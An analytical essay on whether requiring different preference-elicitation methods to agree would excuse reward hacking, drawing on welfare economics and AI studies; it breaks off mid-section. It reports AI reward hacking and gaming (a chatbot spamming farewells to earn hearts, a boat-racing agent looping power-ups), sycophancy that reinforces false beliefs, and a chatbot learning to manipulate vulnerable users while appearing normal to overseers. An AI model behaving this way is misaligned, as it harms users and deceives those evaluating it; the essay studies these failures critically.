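# Whether requiring elicitation methods to agree would excuse real reward-hacking failures

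## What the criterion says and what it might excuse

In AI safety research, a proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what people want, and developers train or select systems to raise it. They rely on proxies because nobody can write down everything people care about in a good answer or a clean house. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, happens when a system raises the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible, and which may learn to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

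To call this a hack, we have to know what the owner wanted, which is clear in the robot's case. It is often less clear with a chatbot, because people's answers about what they want change with how someone asks them. One response is the convergence criterion, under which a proxy can count as having missed a preference only where different elicitation methods agree on that preference. (An elicitation method is any procedure for finding out what someone wants, such as a choice, a rating, a price or a later judgment.) The objection is that every method may measure people's real interests badly, so the rule would hide real harm. Both positions draw mainly on work about human choice, and applying that work to reward hacking requires a further inference.

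### An assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings

Suppose a company lets users give a thumbs-up to an assistant's replies. Its engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies will earn one, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The predicted thumbs-up is a proxy for the useful help the company hopes to get. For a while the two rise together, since people tend to approve of good answers. But people also approve of flattery and cheerful endings, which are easier to produce than good answers.

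Meta has run something very close to this. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions users leave on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They compared three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight training put on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million real prompts. The version with the heaviest weight earned 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the baseline, asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and scored about 16% lower on a helpfulness measure based on expert annotators' judgments. The cause lay in the training data, where users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. In some conversations the model answered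 several unclear messages in a row with a new farewell each time, which Han and colleagues call reward hacking.

Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a production chatbot tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore undervalues such questions. The developers stopped training directly on that prediction and kept it only as one extra score for ranking candidate replies.

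Goodhart's law is economists' name for the general pattern that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) predict that, for systems that learn from rewards, further optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. Proxy failure means that optimising the proxy makes things worse by the standard the proxy was meant to track.

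That definition presupposes a standard, and it matters how definite the standard has to be. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth examines this using a model in which resources are limited and the proxy ignores some features of the world. In the long run, maximising the proxy drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level, because anything spent on those features could have raised the score instead. If at least one ignored feature matters so much that the world with it at its minimum is worse than today's, optimisation must eventually make things worse. The argument requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, not exact quantities of value, and Neth allows the ranking to have gaps. But it must rank the optimised world below today's. If it ranks neither above the other, the proxy hasn't made things worse.

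### The preference reversal

Psychologists began to doubt half a century ago that people always have such an order. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

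Under the standard theory of rational choice, the two tasks should produce the same ranking, because people ask a higher price for what they value more. But in the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness does not explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic built a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes reports its opposite by mistake, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. No parameter values make the model fit the data, and the closest permissible values imply that reversals in the two directions should be equally common. In the first experiment, 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% went the other way. The effect also persisted in a third experiment, in which 14 students played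 the bets for money. They first went through three rounds of choices and prices, in which the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six students reversed at every opportunity, and five more did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

They propose that people use different mental procedures to answer the two questions. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds or the possible loss. Psychologists now speak of constructed preferences, which people form while answering and which therefore depend on how the question is asked.

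One of the interviews that followed shows how the conflict can persist even after it is pointed out. A student had chosen the safer bet three times out of three but priced it at 400 points, against 550 for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that the experimenter walked him through a "money pump", in which he buys the riskier bet for 550 points, swaps it for the one he prefers, and sells that back for 401, leaving him with neither bet and 149 fewer points. He understood at once, but he would not change his choice or cut his price to 399 "just to make myself look rational", because 399 was not what the bet was worth to him. Of the eleven students interviewed, six revised an answer after mild persuasion, three did so only after the money pump, and two held out.

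Suppose a recommendation system learned from such students' prices and steered them to long shots. It would serve them well judged by their prices but badly judged by their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not discuss such systems, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite that experiment as one reason to doubt that the ratings used to train chatbots reflect genuine preferences. In one dataset they found a person who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

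### The rule and its three verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also come closest, among writers on AI, to stating the convergence criterion. Their principle is that a genuine preference should show up consistently across equivalent ways of measuring it. They propose it for sorting training data, so that developers can discard or discount answers with no preference behind them. Using it to decide whether a proxy has failed is an extension, and so is the exact form that follows. (Economics has a near relative in the "unambiguous choice relation", which belongs to the case for the rule.)

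Suppose the proxy scores one possible output, *x*, above another, *y*. We then ask people to compare *x* and *y* using each elicitation method on a fixed list.

- If people put *y* first under every method, the proxy failed.
- If they put *x* first under some methods and *y* first under others, the criterion gives no verdict.
- If they put *x* first under every method, the criterion finds no failure.

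The criterion does not specify how to treat ties. On the natural reading, a tie under any method means the methods do not agree, so the case gets no verdict.

For the thumbs-up assistant, suppose the methods are an immediate rating, a blind side-by-side choice (the user sees both replies without knowing which one the proxy scored higher) and a judgment a week later. If a user types something unclear, reply *x* is another warm goodbye, and reply *y* asks what the user meant. Very likely the user rates the goodbye poorly, chooses the question in the side-by-side comparison, and still prefers it a week later. The criterion would then count the goodbye as a failure, and hardly anyone would disagree.

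However, the immediate rating could disagree with the proxy here only because the reward model had mispredicted it. The model had learned that goodbyes please people at the end of a conversation, but the assistant produced them in the middle. When the reward model predicts the immediate rating accurately, the rating and the proxy agree by construction, so including that rating among the methods rules out a finding of failure before any user is asked. How strict the criterion is therefore depends on which methods are included.

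In the next case, a user in the middle of a quarrel asks what to write to a former partner. Reply *x* is a message ready to send, while *y* asks what the user wants to say and helps to draft it. The user gives *x* a thumbs-up and also prefers it to *y* in a side-by-side comparison. A week later, the user has sent the message, the quarrel is worse, and the user wishes the assistant had given *y*. The criterion yields no verdict here because the elicitation methods disagree.

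Real data point the same way, though no study has put all three questions to the same people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Conversations in which users risked handing over personal decisions of this kind got thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. The rate was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had already acted on the assistant's words, often with signs of regret. But these are different conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated another reply. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same people rate replies twice, using a browser extension that asked for the second rating when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Across 71 pairs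 of ratings, trust in the replies changed, mostly downward. The study had only eight participants, so this is weak evidence, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues deliberately leave open which rating is correct.

A split can appear in less than a week. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score individual replies from 1 to 7 and also choose between replies in pairs. The two methods disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were rarer. Even so, a rule that gives no verdict when methods disagree could fail to give one very often.

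The last user suspects the neighbours of spying. Reply *x* confirms the suspicion, while *y* asks for the evidence and suggests other explanations. The user rates *x* highly, chooses it over *y*, and is still convinced and grateful a week later. All three methods favour *x*, so it does not count as a failure under the criterion. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 conversations in which users had adopted elaborate false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and most of those users still expressed belief rather than regret. Among rated conversations, those with signs of such beliefs had an above-average share of thumbs-ups. The best-known case of a sycophantic assistant is OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update.

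### What "excuse" can mean

The criterion gives no verdict when elicitation methods disagree, and the reason depends on which of two versions one holds. On the weak version, a missed preference is unproven, though better evidence may yet reveal one. On the strong version, there was no preference to miss. The user with the quarrel had one reaction on the day and another a week later, and no further fact about what that user "really" wanted could show that the assistant failed. *Goodhart*, an online essay on how AI systems might learn human values, starts from a similar premise, that there are no true values, only inferred values to compare with other inferred values. It still counts it as bad behaviour when a system models people in ways they disapprove of. In Neth's terms, the strong version treats every disagreement between methods as a gap in the order of better and worse, and there can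 be no proxy failure where there is such a gap.

When elicitation methods disagree, only the strong version of the criterion excuses the proxy, because it implies that the proxy missed no preference. The weak version implies only that a miss has not been shown. In practice this difference can disappear. If a company releases each new model unless someone has shown that it fails its users, it will release the model whether the failure is unproven or non-existent. If the company instead had to show that the model serves its users before releasing it, the same disagreement would hold the model back. The weak version does not settle which policy is right, so someone has to choose a default, and a company with a product to ship has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

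The objection to the criterion is that people can be wrong about what is good for them however they are asked, and several methods can be wrong in the same way. A rule that counts something as a failure only when every method detects it will therefore miss real harm.

The danger of excusing a real failure is greatest in two cases. When the methods split, a single favourable rating is enough to block a finding of failure, even if the later regret was the better guide. When they wrongly agree, as with the user and the neighbours, no method detects the harm, and the weak version of the criterion does not help because there is no disagreement. A defender can reply that the criterion concerns preferences, and that finding no missed preference is not the same as finding no harm. That reply is sound, but it concedes that a system can pass the test and still damage a person's real interests. Ghafouri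 and colleagues admit a related limit of their own checks, since someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give steady answers to a different question from the one intended.

How far the objection holds depends partly on principle and partly on the documented cases. Why require methods to agree, and can any measurement meet that standard? Would a less strict test have the same benefits? Which documented cases of reward hacking would the rule excuse? Does disagreement between methods show that a person has no preference, or only that the methods are poor? On what grounds can anyone criticize a system that people approve of however they are asked? Any rule will sometimes find a failure where there is none and sometimes miss a real one. Who should bear the consequences of those mistakes?

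## The case for requiring elicitation methods to agree

Welfare economists ran into this problem before AI developers did. They usually judge whether a change makes people better off by asking what those people would choose, but choices can shift with details that seem irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) recalls an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already had a mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while students who could take either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same things. Having held a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

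Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying only on the points where a person's choices agree, instead of deciding which answer is the true one. Their paper makes the most fully worked-out case for something like the convergence criterion, but it is about welfare economics, not AI, so every application of its results to proxies here is an extension.

### Unambiguous choice

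Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options open to the person and *d* is an "ancillary condition", or frame. A frame is a feature of the setting that may change the choice but that someone evaluating the outcome should ignore, such as the time of the choice, the option labelled as the status quo, or a number the person happened to see beforehand. To tell frames from real features of the options, they suggest imagining that somebody else decides on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so colour is a feature of the car, but the time when the person chooses does not carry over in the same way and is therefore part of the frame.

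*C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from *X* under *d*. Then *x* P∗ *y* means that the person is never willing to choose *y* when *x* is available, so *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any pair (*X*, *d*) in which *X* contains both. They need not choose *x* either, since they may prefer a third option.

A second experiment that Infante and colleagues describe suggests a small example. Workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and those who chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often. Imagine one such worker with three possible snacks and two frames:

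| Snacks on offer | Choice after lunch | Choice in late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, chocolate bar | Apple | Chocolate bar |
| Apple, cracker | Apple | Apple |
| Chocolate bar, cracker | Chocolate bar | Chocolate bar |
| All three | Apple | Chocolate bar |

The worker never takes the cracker when anything else is available, so the apple and the chocolate bar both rank above it under P∗, with neither ranked above the other. An office that supplied only crackers would serve this worker badly, but we can't tell from the choices whether it should order apples or chocolate. Adding frames can remove rankings but never create them. If the worker took a cracker over an apple even once under a third frame, such as with colleagues watching, the apple would no longer rank above the cracker.

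In this example, each frame produces a consistent ranking. When this is true and every set of options appears under every frame, Bernheim and Rangel prove that *x* P∗ *y* holds exactly when every frame ranks *x* above *y*. This is the convergence criterion with frames in place of elicitation methods, except that P∗ concerns only choices. In a 2016 paper, Bernheim argues that people's reports of their own well-being can help an economist work out what they would choose, but that choice should remain the foundation. A criterion that treats thumbs-ups as equal to choices goes further than he does.

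### Why stop at P∗

A ranking used to recommend changes must not run in a circle. Otherwise someone could approve a series of improvements and end up where they began, like the student in the money pump. P∗ never runs in a circle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it ranked *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, and the person had to choose from all three. Whichever they chose, the option ranked just above it would also be available. But P∗ ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when both are available, so the circle is impossible. The same reasoning covers any number of options.

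The proof assumes that the person is willing to choose something, and it requires data on choices from larger sets as well as pairs. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, but picks *a* when all three are on offer. That last choice breaks the cycle because the person has chosen *a* with *c* available, whereas the pairwise choices alone would leave the cycle in place. AI developers often ask people to compare replies two at a time. A convergence criterion that used only such comparisons could, in principle, reject each of three replies in favour of another.

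Bernheim and Rangel's main argument for P∗ is that no criterion can make more comparisons than P∗ without overruling some of the person's choices. A criterion overrules a choice if it calls an option improvable within a set from which the person, under some accepted frame, would choose it. P∗ never does this. A criterion that ranks nothing never does either, so the property is easy to satisfy. But P∗ also makes every comparison that any criterion with this property can make. Suppose a rival puts *x* above *y* where P∗ does not. Then the person would choose *y* from some set containing both. The rival calls *y* improvable in that set, so it overrules the choice.

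The same reasoning applies to a proxy. If a user would pick the proxy's favoured reply under a frame that everyone accepts as fair, then calling that reply a failure means telling the user that one of their own choices was wrong. It may have been, but the fact that the user's choices conflict isn't enough to show this, since the conflict counts equally against the choices on the other side.

Because of this restraint, P∗ can leave a great deal unranked. Bernheim accepts partial conclusions. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame, the economist can conclude that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them and leave the exact value open. A pricing system that put its value at $10 would still be wrong. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P∗ comes close to the standard ranking by preference when conflicts between choices are small. They admit that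 it may rank very little when the conflicts are severe, a difficulty that the economist Michael Mandler calls policy paralysis.

### Removing suspect choices

So far every choice counts, including the ones people make when confused. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst delete some choices before applying P∗. Deleting choices can add rankings but never remove them.

Their main reason for deleting a choice is that the person misread the options. The person may have noticed only a few of them, forgotten something relevant, or predicted the consequences wrongly despite the available information. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but nobody would infer that they wanted to walk into traffic. In another example, a person picks one option when both are described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing.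 If the room turns out to have been dark, the first choice is the better guide to what the person wants.

Brain scans, psychological findings or a simple test of what the person knew can show that a choice is suspect, but they cannot replace choices as the basis for the final ranking. Bernheim and Rangel therefore define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices made in sound ones. They would provisionally mark a choice as suspect if most people would doubt it but evidence is lacking, then check how much the conclusion depends on leaving it out.

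They are wary of quicker ways to settle a conflict. Going with whatever the person chooses most often is unreliable because an analyst can add as many frames as they like, and a rare frame may be the one in which people think most clearly. Asking the person which of their choices should count only yields another choice, which also needs justification. Timing is an unreliable guide too, because choosing in advance protects people from momentary impulses but may leave them with a poorer grasp of what they are choosing.

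If suspect judgments can be deleted, the criterion can sometimes yield a verdict on the user who came to regret the message to a former partner. If the user had overlooked something in plain view, such as the former partner's request for no further contact, both favourable judgments from that day are suspect. Deleting them leaves only the later, unfavourable judgment, so the reply counts as a failure. If the user understood the situation and was unlucky, all the judgments stand and there is still no verdict. Regret alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, but Bernheim and Rangel accept a person's own statement that they misunderstood something as a possible reason to discount a choice.

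For people whose judgment is impaired throughout, such as patients with dementia, they suggest using the choices of similar people who reason soundly. The user who believes that the neighbours are spying might belong to this group. But the verdict would then depend on other people's answers, and it would no longer matter whether the user's own answers agreed.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

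More ambitiously, many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct the consistent preferences the person would have acted on with full information, attention and self-control. If they could do this, elicitation methods wouldn't need to agree, because the analyst could find out which answer was right.

Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no underlying preference to reconstruct. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise has the same feelings as an ordinary man named Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is more prominent. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment.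 If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent one without making an error in reasoning. He might adopt a fixed ranking to be consistent, but it would be arbitrary, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same energy, because the tariffs are confusing, has made a mistake by its own standards. That case is easy because the tariffs have an objective, undisputed ranking from cheapest to most expensive. The robot that hides clutter in the wrong cabinets is similar. There is no such ranking for cake and fruit, and probably none for many pairs of chatbot replies.

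This criticism helps the convergence criterion because it undermines the main reason for thinking that one of two conflicting answers must be correct. But Infante and colleagues also direct it at Bernheim and Rangel, whose approach they consider similar to the reconstruction of hidden preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's approach throws out choices that come from impaired reasoning and then trusts only those that do not vary with context. In a later book, Sugden asked why the measure of people's welfare should be independent of context if their choices depend on it.

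Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, replies that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives if we stop treating preferences as the foundation. On this view, people come to a choice with desires about features of the options. For example, they want a snack that is cheap, healthy and tasty, and they combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose. If one snack serves the desires better however they combine them, they should choose it in every frame. Unambiguous choice is then good evidence about their interests, and we don't need to assume that they have a perfectly rational chooser hidden inside them. If the desires are too vague to settle which snack is better, different frames can lead people to different choices without any of those choices being mistaken.

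Bernheim's later work fits this reading. It treats "true preferences" as a useful fiction and distinguishes judgments about what people want for its own sake from judgments about how to get it. In one example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears. She is mistaken about what is in the box, not about which fruit she wants. An economist can correct that mistake by her own standards without assuming that she has a complete ranking of everything in her head.

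Thoma gives two reasons for leaving conflicting choices unranked. The person's desires may be too imprecise to favour either option, or the evidence may be too thin to show which choice was a mistake. Imprecise desires support the strong version of the convergence criterion, because there is then no preference for the elicitation methods to miss, but thin evidence supports only the weak version. An economist who defers to people's choices can treat both situations alike. Someone investigating an AI system cannot, because thin evidence is a reason to collect more.

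Thoma also puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a choice mistaken. In welfare economics that burden protects people from officials who think they know better, but in a dispute about reward hacking it would also protect the company that trained the system. This raises the separate question of whether false alarms are worse than missed failures.

### Consistency tests on AI training data

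Ghafouri and colleagues take their consistency principle from psychology and survey research rather than welfare economics. To test how well chatbot ratings meet it, they reanalysed two datasets. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people score possible requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers compared scores that the same person had given to similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By that measure, 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) and 136 of 683 in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent. When they counted PRISM pairs much more broadly, the rate was 55%.

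Some of these gaps are between scores for different replies, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same reply as well as the same prompt. The cleanest evidence of changed minds comes from 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply, by the same model, to the same prompt. In those cases, the gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35.

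Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion to report, as with the polite greeting that one person scored three different ways. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness. In one of them, a person gave a reply that merely repeated the prompt a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled view.

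This sorting depended on the researchers' own sense of whether anyone could have a stable preference about a given exchange, so it cannot prove that the raters had none. It does show why inconsistency alone cannot establish the strong version, since a rater can score carelessly and still have a definite preference. For example, the person who gave a useless reply 47 points presumably did not want a chatbot that repeats its prompts.

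The PluriHarms data also include three pairs of requests that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

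In PluriHarms, demanding consistency made AI systems look worse, though one might expect it to make them look better by discarding complaints along with noise. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's scores. The steadier half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the less steady raters therefore raised the average, and the researchers report that it flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

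The flips come from simulated panels of five raters, and the headline percentage may combine two separate counts. The appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when the panels came only from the steadier half of raters and 11 when they came only from the other half. The measure of steadiness is also questionable, because requests on the same topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who scores every request about self-injury near 100 will look steady, while someone who separates the mild requests from the severe ones may not. Part of the 13-point gap could reflect this. The result is still a good reason not to assume that consistency tests favour leniency.

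Such a filter removes the raters who seem unreliable and counts votes among the rest, so it still produces a verdict, whereas the convergence criterion withholds one. It is also less cautious than Bernheim and Rangel's method, which requires evidence of confusion before discarding a choice. They point out that any behaviour looks coherent if one examines a small enough part of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also don't demand complete agreement. If someone chooses one reply over another in 75% of contexts, they would treat this as a weak preference and train on it, provided that the variation doesn't merely follow the wording or order of the options. They leave open whether filtering raters would produce better models. Their tests miss people who consistently rate the wrong thing, so they recommend identifying these people through interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups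 respond to the same items.

### Judging a proxy without true values

Charlie Steiner, a writer on AI alignment, offers the most radical support for the strong version. He denies that there is a fixed set of true values, which a common account of Goodhart's law assumes when it describes a proxy drifting away from them. A person is a physical system, and we can say what they want only by modelling them as an agent with beliefs, desires and lapses. Several models may fit the same behaviour but assign the person different desires, and even complete knowledge of their brain might not single one out. We therefore have only inferred values to compare.

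Clear cases of reward hacking still count as failures on this account. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent learned to circle through the same three power-ups, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Any sensible model of the programmers implies that they wanted the boat to race and misjudged what maximising the score would lead to. Agreement between these models serves the same purpose as agreement between elicitation methods in the convergence criterion.

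Steiner argues that a system can still behave badly where the models disagree. People have preferences about how others interpret them, and a system behaves badly if it interprets them in a way they would reject. The assistant trained on thumbs-ups probably does this, since few users would accept "whatever makes them press the button" as an account of what they want. Steiner also counts it as bad behaviour to settle a conflict between models in a way that people dislike, or to push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

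This gives the user with the quarrel a possible complaint that they would not have under P∗. The user may well want their calm judgments to outrank their heated ones, and a system that followed the heated judgment would then have settled the conflict in a way they reject. Bernheim and Rangel treat that wish as one more choice that needs justification. Steiner accepts the circularity and thinks people may have no deeper reason for wanting an AI system to interpret them in a particular way. When disagreement is widespread, P∗ leaves the options unranked, while Steiner would try to keep AI systems away from such situations.

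## The objection that agreement is too strict a test

Critics of the convergence criterion can draw on arguments from several fields. Economists supplied two of them and political philosophers a third, and only the last was worked out for AI systems. As premises, they are:

1. Small conflicts among people's answers stop the criterion from finding fault with a wide range of outcomes.
2. The people on whom it gives no verdict are the people a system can most easily exploit.
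3. A person's answers can all agree and still be a poor guide to that person's real interests.
4. A system can cause the very disagreement that prevents a finding against it.

Critics conclude that a rule requiring elicitation methods to agree would excuse real failures. Their premises don't depend on one another, so a defender of the rule has to answer each one.

### Small conflicts and many optima

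Suppose A has a sack of rice and B wants to trade beans for it. A wants at least 1.1 sacks of beans and B would give up to 1.35, so any amount in between leaves both better off. Now suppose their answers depend on how the question is framed. A's minimum varies from 0.9 to 1.3 sacks and B's maximum from 1.1 to 1.6, with the earlier values as the midpoints. A gains under every framing only if the amount is above 1.3, and B only if it is below 1.1. No amount meets both conditions, so no trade is an unambiguous gain for both.

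Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no change would benefit someone without harming someone else. By that test, leaving the rice with A is now optimal. If the trade goes ahead at 1.2, the new outcome is optimal too, because no price for reversing the trade would suit both people under every frame. The test therefore provides no basis for choosing between trading and not trading.

Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, proves that this happens on a large scale. He gives each person a ranking very close to P∗ and asks which ways of dividing a society's goods are Pareto optimal. In the textbook economy with two people and two goods, the optimal divisions form a curve within the two-dimensional space of all divisions. When people's values vary with the frame, the optimal divisions can fill an area instead. From almost any of these divisions, a small shift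 of goods in any direction leads to another optimum. A government that started from such a division would have no reason to respond to a small distortion.

Mandler's 2008 working paper of the same title traces this to the gap between what people will pay for a little more of something and what they demand to give up a little. In the textbook economy, a single price has to suit everyone exactly, so a small shift in the division breaks the match. When each person has a range of prices at which they would not trade, the ranges usually still overlap after the shift.

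Even a small variation in values can make every division optimal. Suppose A values a sack of rice at 1.19 sacks of beans and B values it at 1.21, however much each of them owns. With fixed values, rice should keep moving from A to B until A runs out of rice or B runs out of beans. But if each value varies by 0.02 in either direction, A's range is 1.17 to 1.21 and B's is 1.19 to 1.23. The ranges overlap, so no trade is an unambiguous gain, however the goods are divided.

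This works because A and B had almost the same values. If A's range is 0.9 to 1.3 and B's is 1.6 to 2.0, both unambiguously gain at any price between 1.3 and 1.6. The criterion therefore misses small losses first and can still detect large ones. For example, a boat that circles through the same power-ups and never finishes the race would not count as optimal.

But small losses can add up. In one of Mandler's examples, a person switches from the status quo only if the alternative is better by some minimum premium. Suppose the premium is 10 points, and each new release of a chatbot is 6 points worse for the user than the one before. The user would keep whichever of two successive releases they already had, so neither ranks above the other. After two releases the loss is 12 points, so the user would choose the original whether they had it or the latest release. A company that compares each release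 only with its predecessor would never discover this cumulative loss.

Mandler's theorem concerns whole societies, so applying it to a proxy takes a further step. Suppose that a company counts reply *x* as a failure only if every user prefers *y* under every elicitation method. If each user independently has a 99% chance of preferring *y* under every method, the chance that all 1,000 users do is about 1 in 23,000. An investigator can instead apply the criterion to each user separately and report how many users the proxy failed. Each user's preference must then hold under every elicitation method, but users no longer have to agree with one another.

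That helps, but Mandler's diagnosis also applies to a single user. The working paper attributes the problem to the Pareto test, which is so demanding that almost any policy can pass as optimal, and notes that a ranking like P∗ applies the same test across one person's frames. *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2016) proposes adding up gains and losses across people. A planner who does this can often identify a single best division even though individuals can't rank everything for themselves. The planner must still judge whose gain is larger, and a list of elicitation methods doesn't provide that judgment.

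This argument counts against both versions of the criterion. On the weak version, small failures may be real but are very hard to prove. On the strong version, they aren't failures, and a company could ignore them without making a mistake. Mandler's later paper describes the economists' approach in the strong form. The argument doesn't prove the strong version false, but anyone who holds it would have to accept, on the basis of quite small inconsistencies, that a great many outcomes are equally beyond criticism.

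### No verdict on the people whom the frame moves

Goldin and Reck are economists who study how defaults affect behaviour. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), they object that Bernheim and Rangel's approach yields no conclusions about inconsistent choosers, "the very group whose behavior is shaped by the choice of frame".

In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose that 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If no one rejects an option because it is the default, 40% would share their data under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would accept whichever default they were given. P∗ contains the preferences of the 75% who would make the same choice under both policies. But the choice of policy affects only the other 25%, whose preferences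 P∗ does not contain.

The company also sees each customer under only one policy and usually can't tell which group a customer belongs to. AI developers have the same problem with thumbs-up ratings. Each rating records one reaction to one reply, so they can't tell whether a user's answers agree without asking again in a different way.

Now suppose that a system earns a point for every permission and controls the default. Switching from opt-in to opt-out gains it 25 points for every hundred customers, all from those who follow the default. Customers who make the same choice under both policies add the same number of points under both, so any gain from framing alone must come from people whose answers conflict. Training that rewards a higher score will favour the framings that move these people most, even if no one at the company intends it. By the definition of a framing effect, then, they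 are the easiest people to exploit in this way. But a system can also raise its score by deceiving people whose answers are consistent.

There is experimental evidence that a model can learn in training to single out a small minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, some of whom brought it problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from the descriptions and encourage them. It behaved normally with the rest, so an investigator who looked at typical conversations would have seen little wrong.

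The researchers simulated the users and deliberately included clues to their vulnerability. They didn't ask the users to judge the replies by several methods, so we don't know whether the answers would have conflicted. Some users might have approved of the harmful advice whichever method was used. The experiment supports the claim that a system can find and target exploitable people, but not the claim that these people answer inconsistently across methods.

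Goldin and Reck's complaint is most damaging to the weak version of the criterion. They assume that inconsistent customers do have a preference, defined by how well each option serves the customer's own objectives. The weak version allows for such a preference, but these customers get no finding in their favour until someone discovers what it is. A defender of the strong version can reject the assumption, because some customers may have no view on data sharing, and in those cases the criterion would not miss a real preference.

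But that reply doesn't cover everyone who follows a default. In one of Goldin and Reck's models, passive customers have definite preferences but never consider any option except the default. If many of the 25% are like this, the strong version is wrong about them. Their choices conflict because they weren't paying attention, and the company has profited from their inattention.

### Interests that the answers do not register

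Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer. They admit that this assumption fails when someone makes the same mistake under every frame. Political philosophers have spent decades on a version of this problem in which the person is unaware of the mistake.

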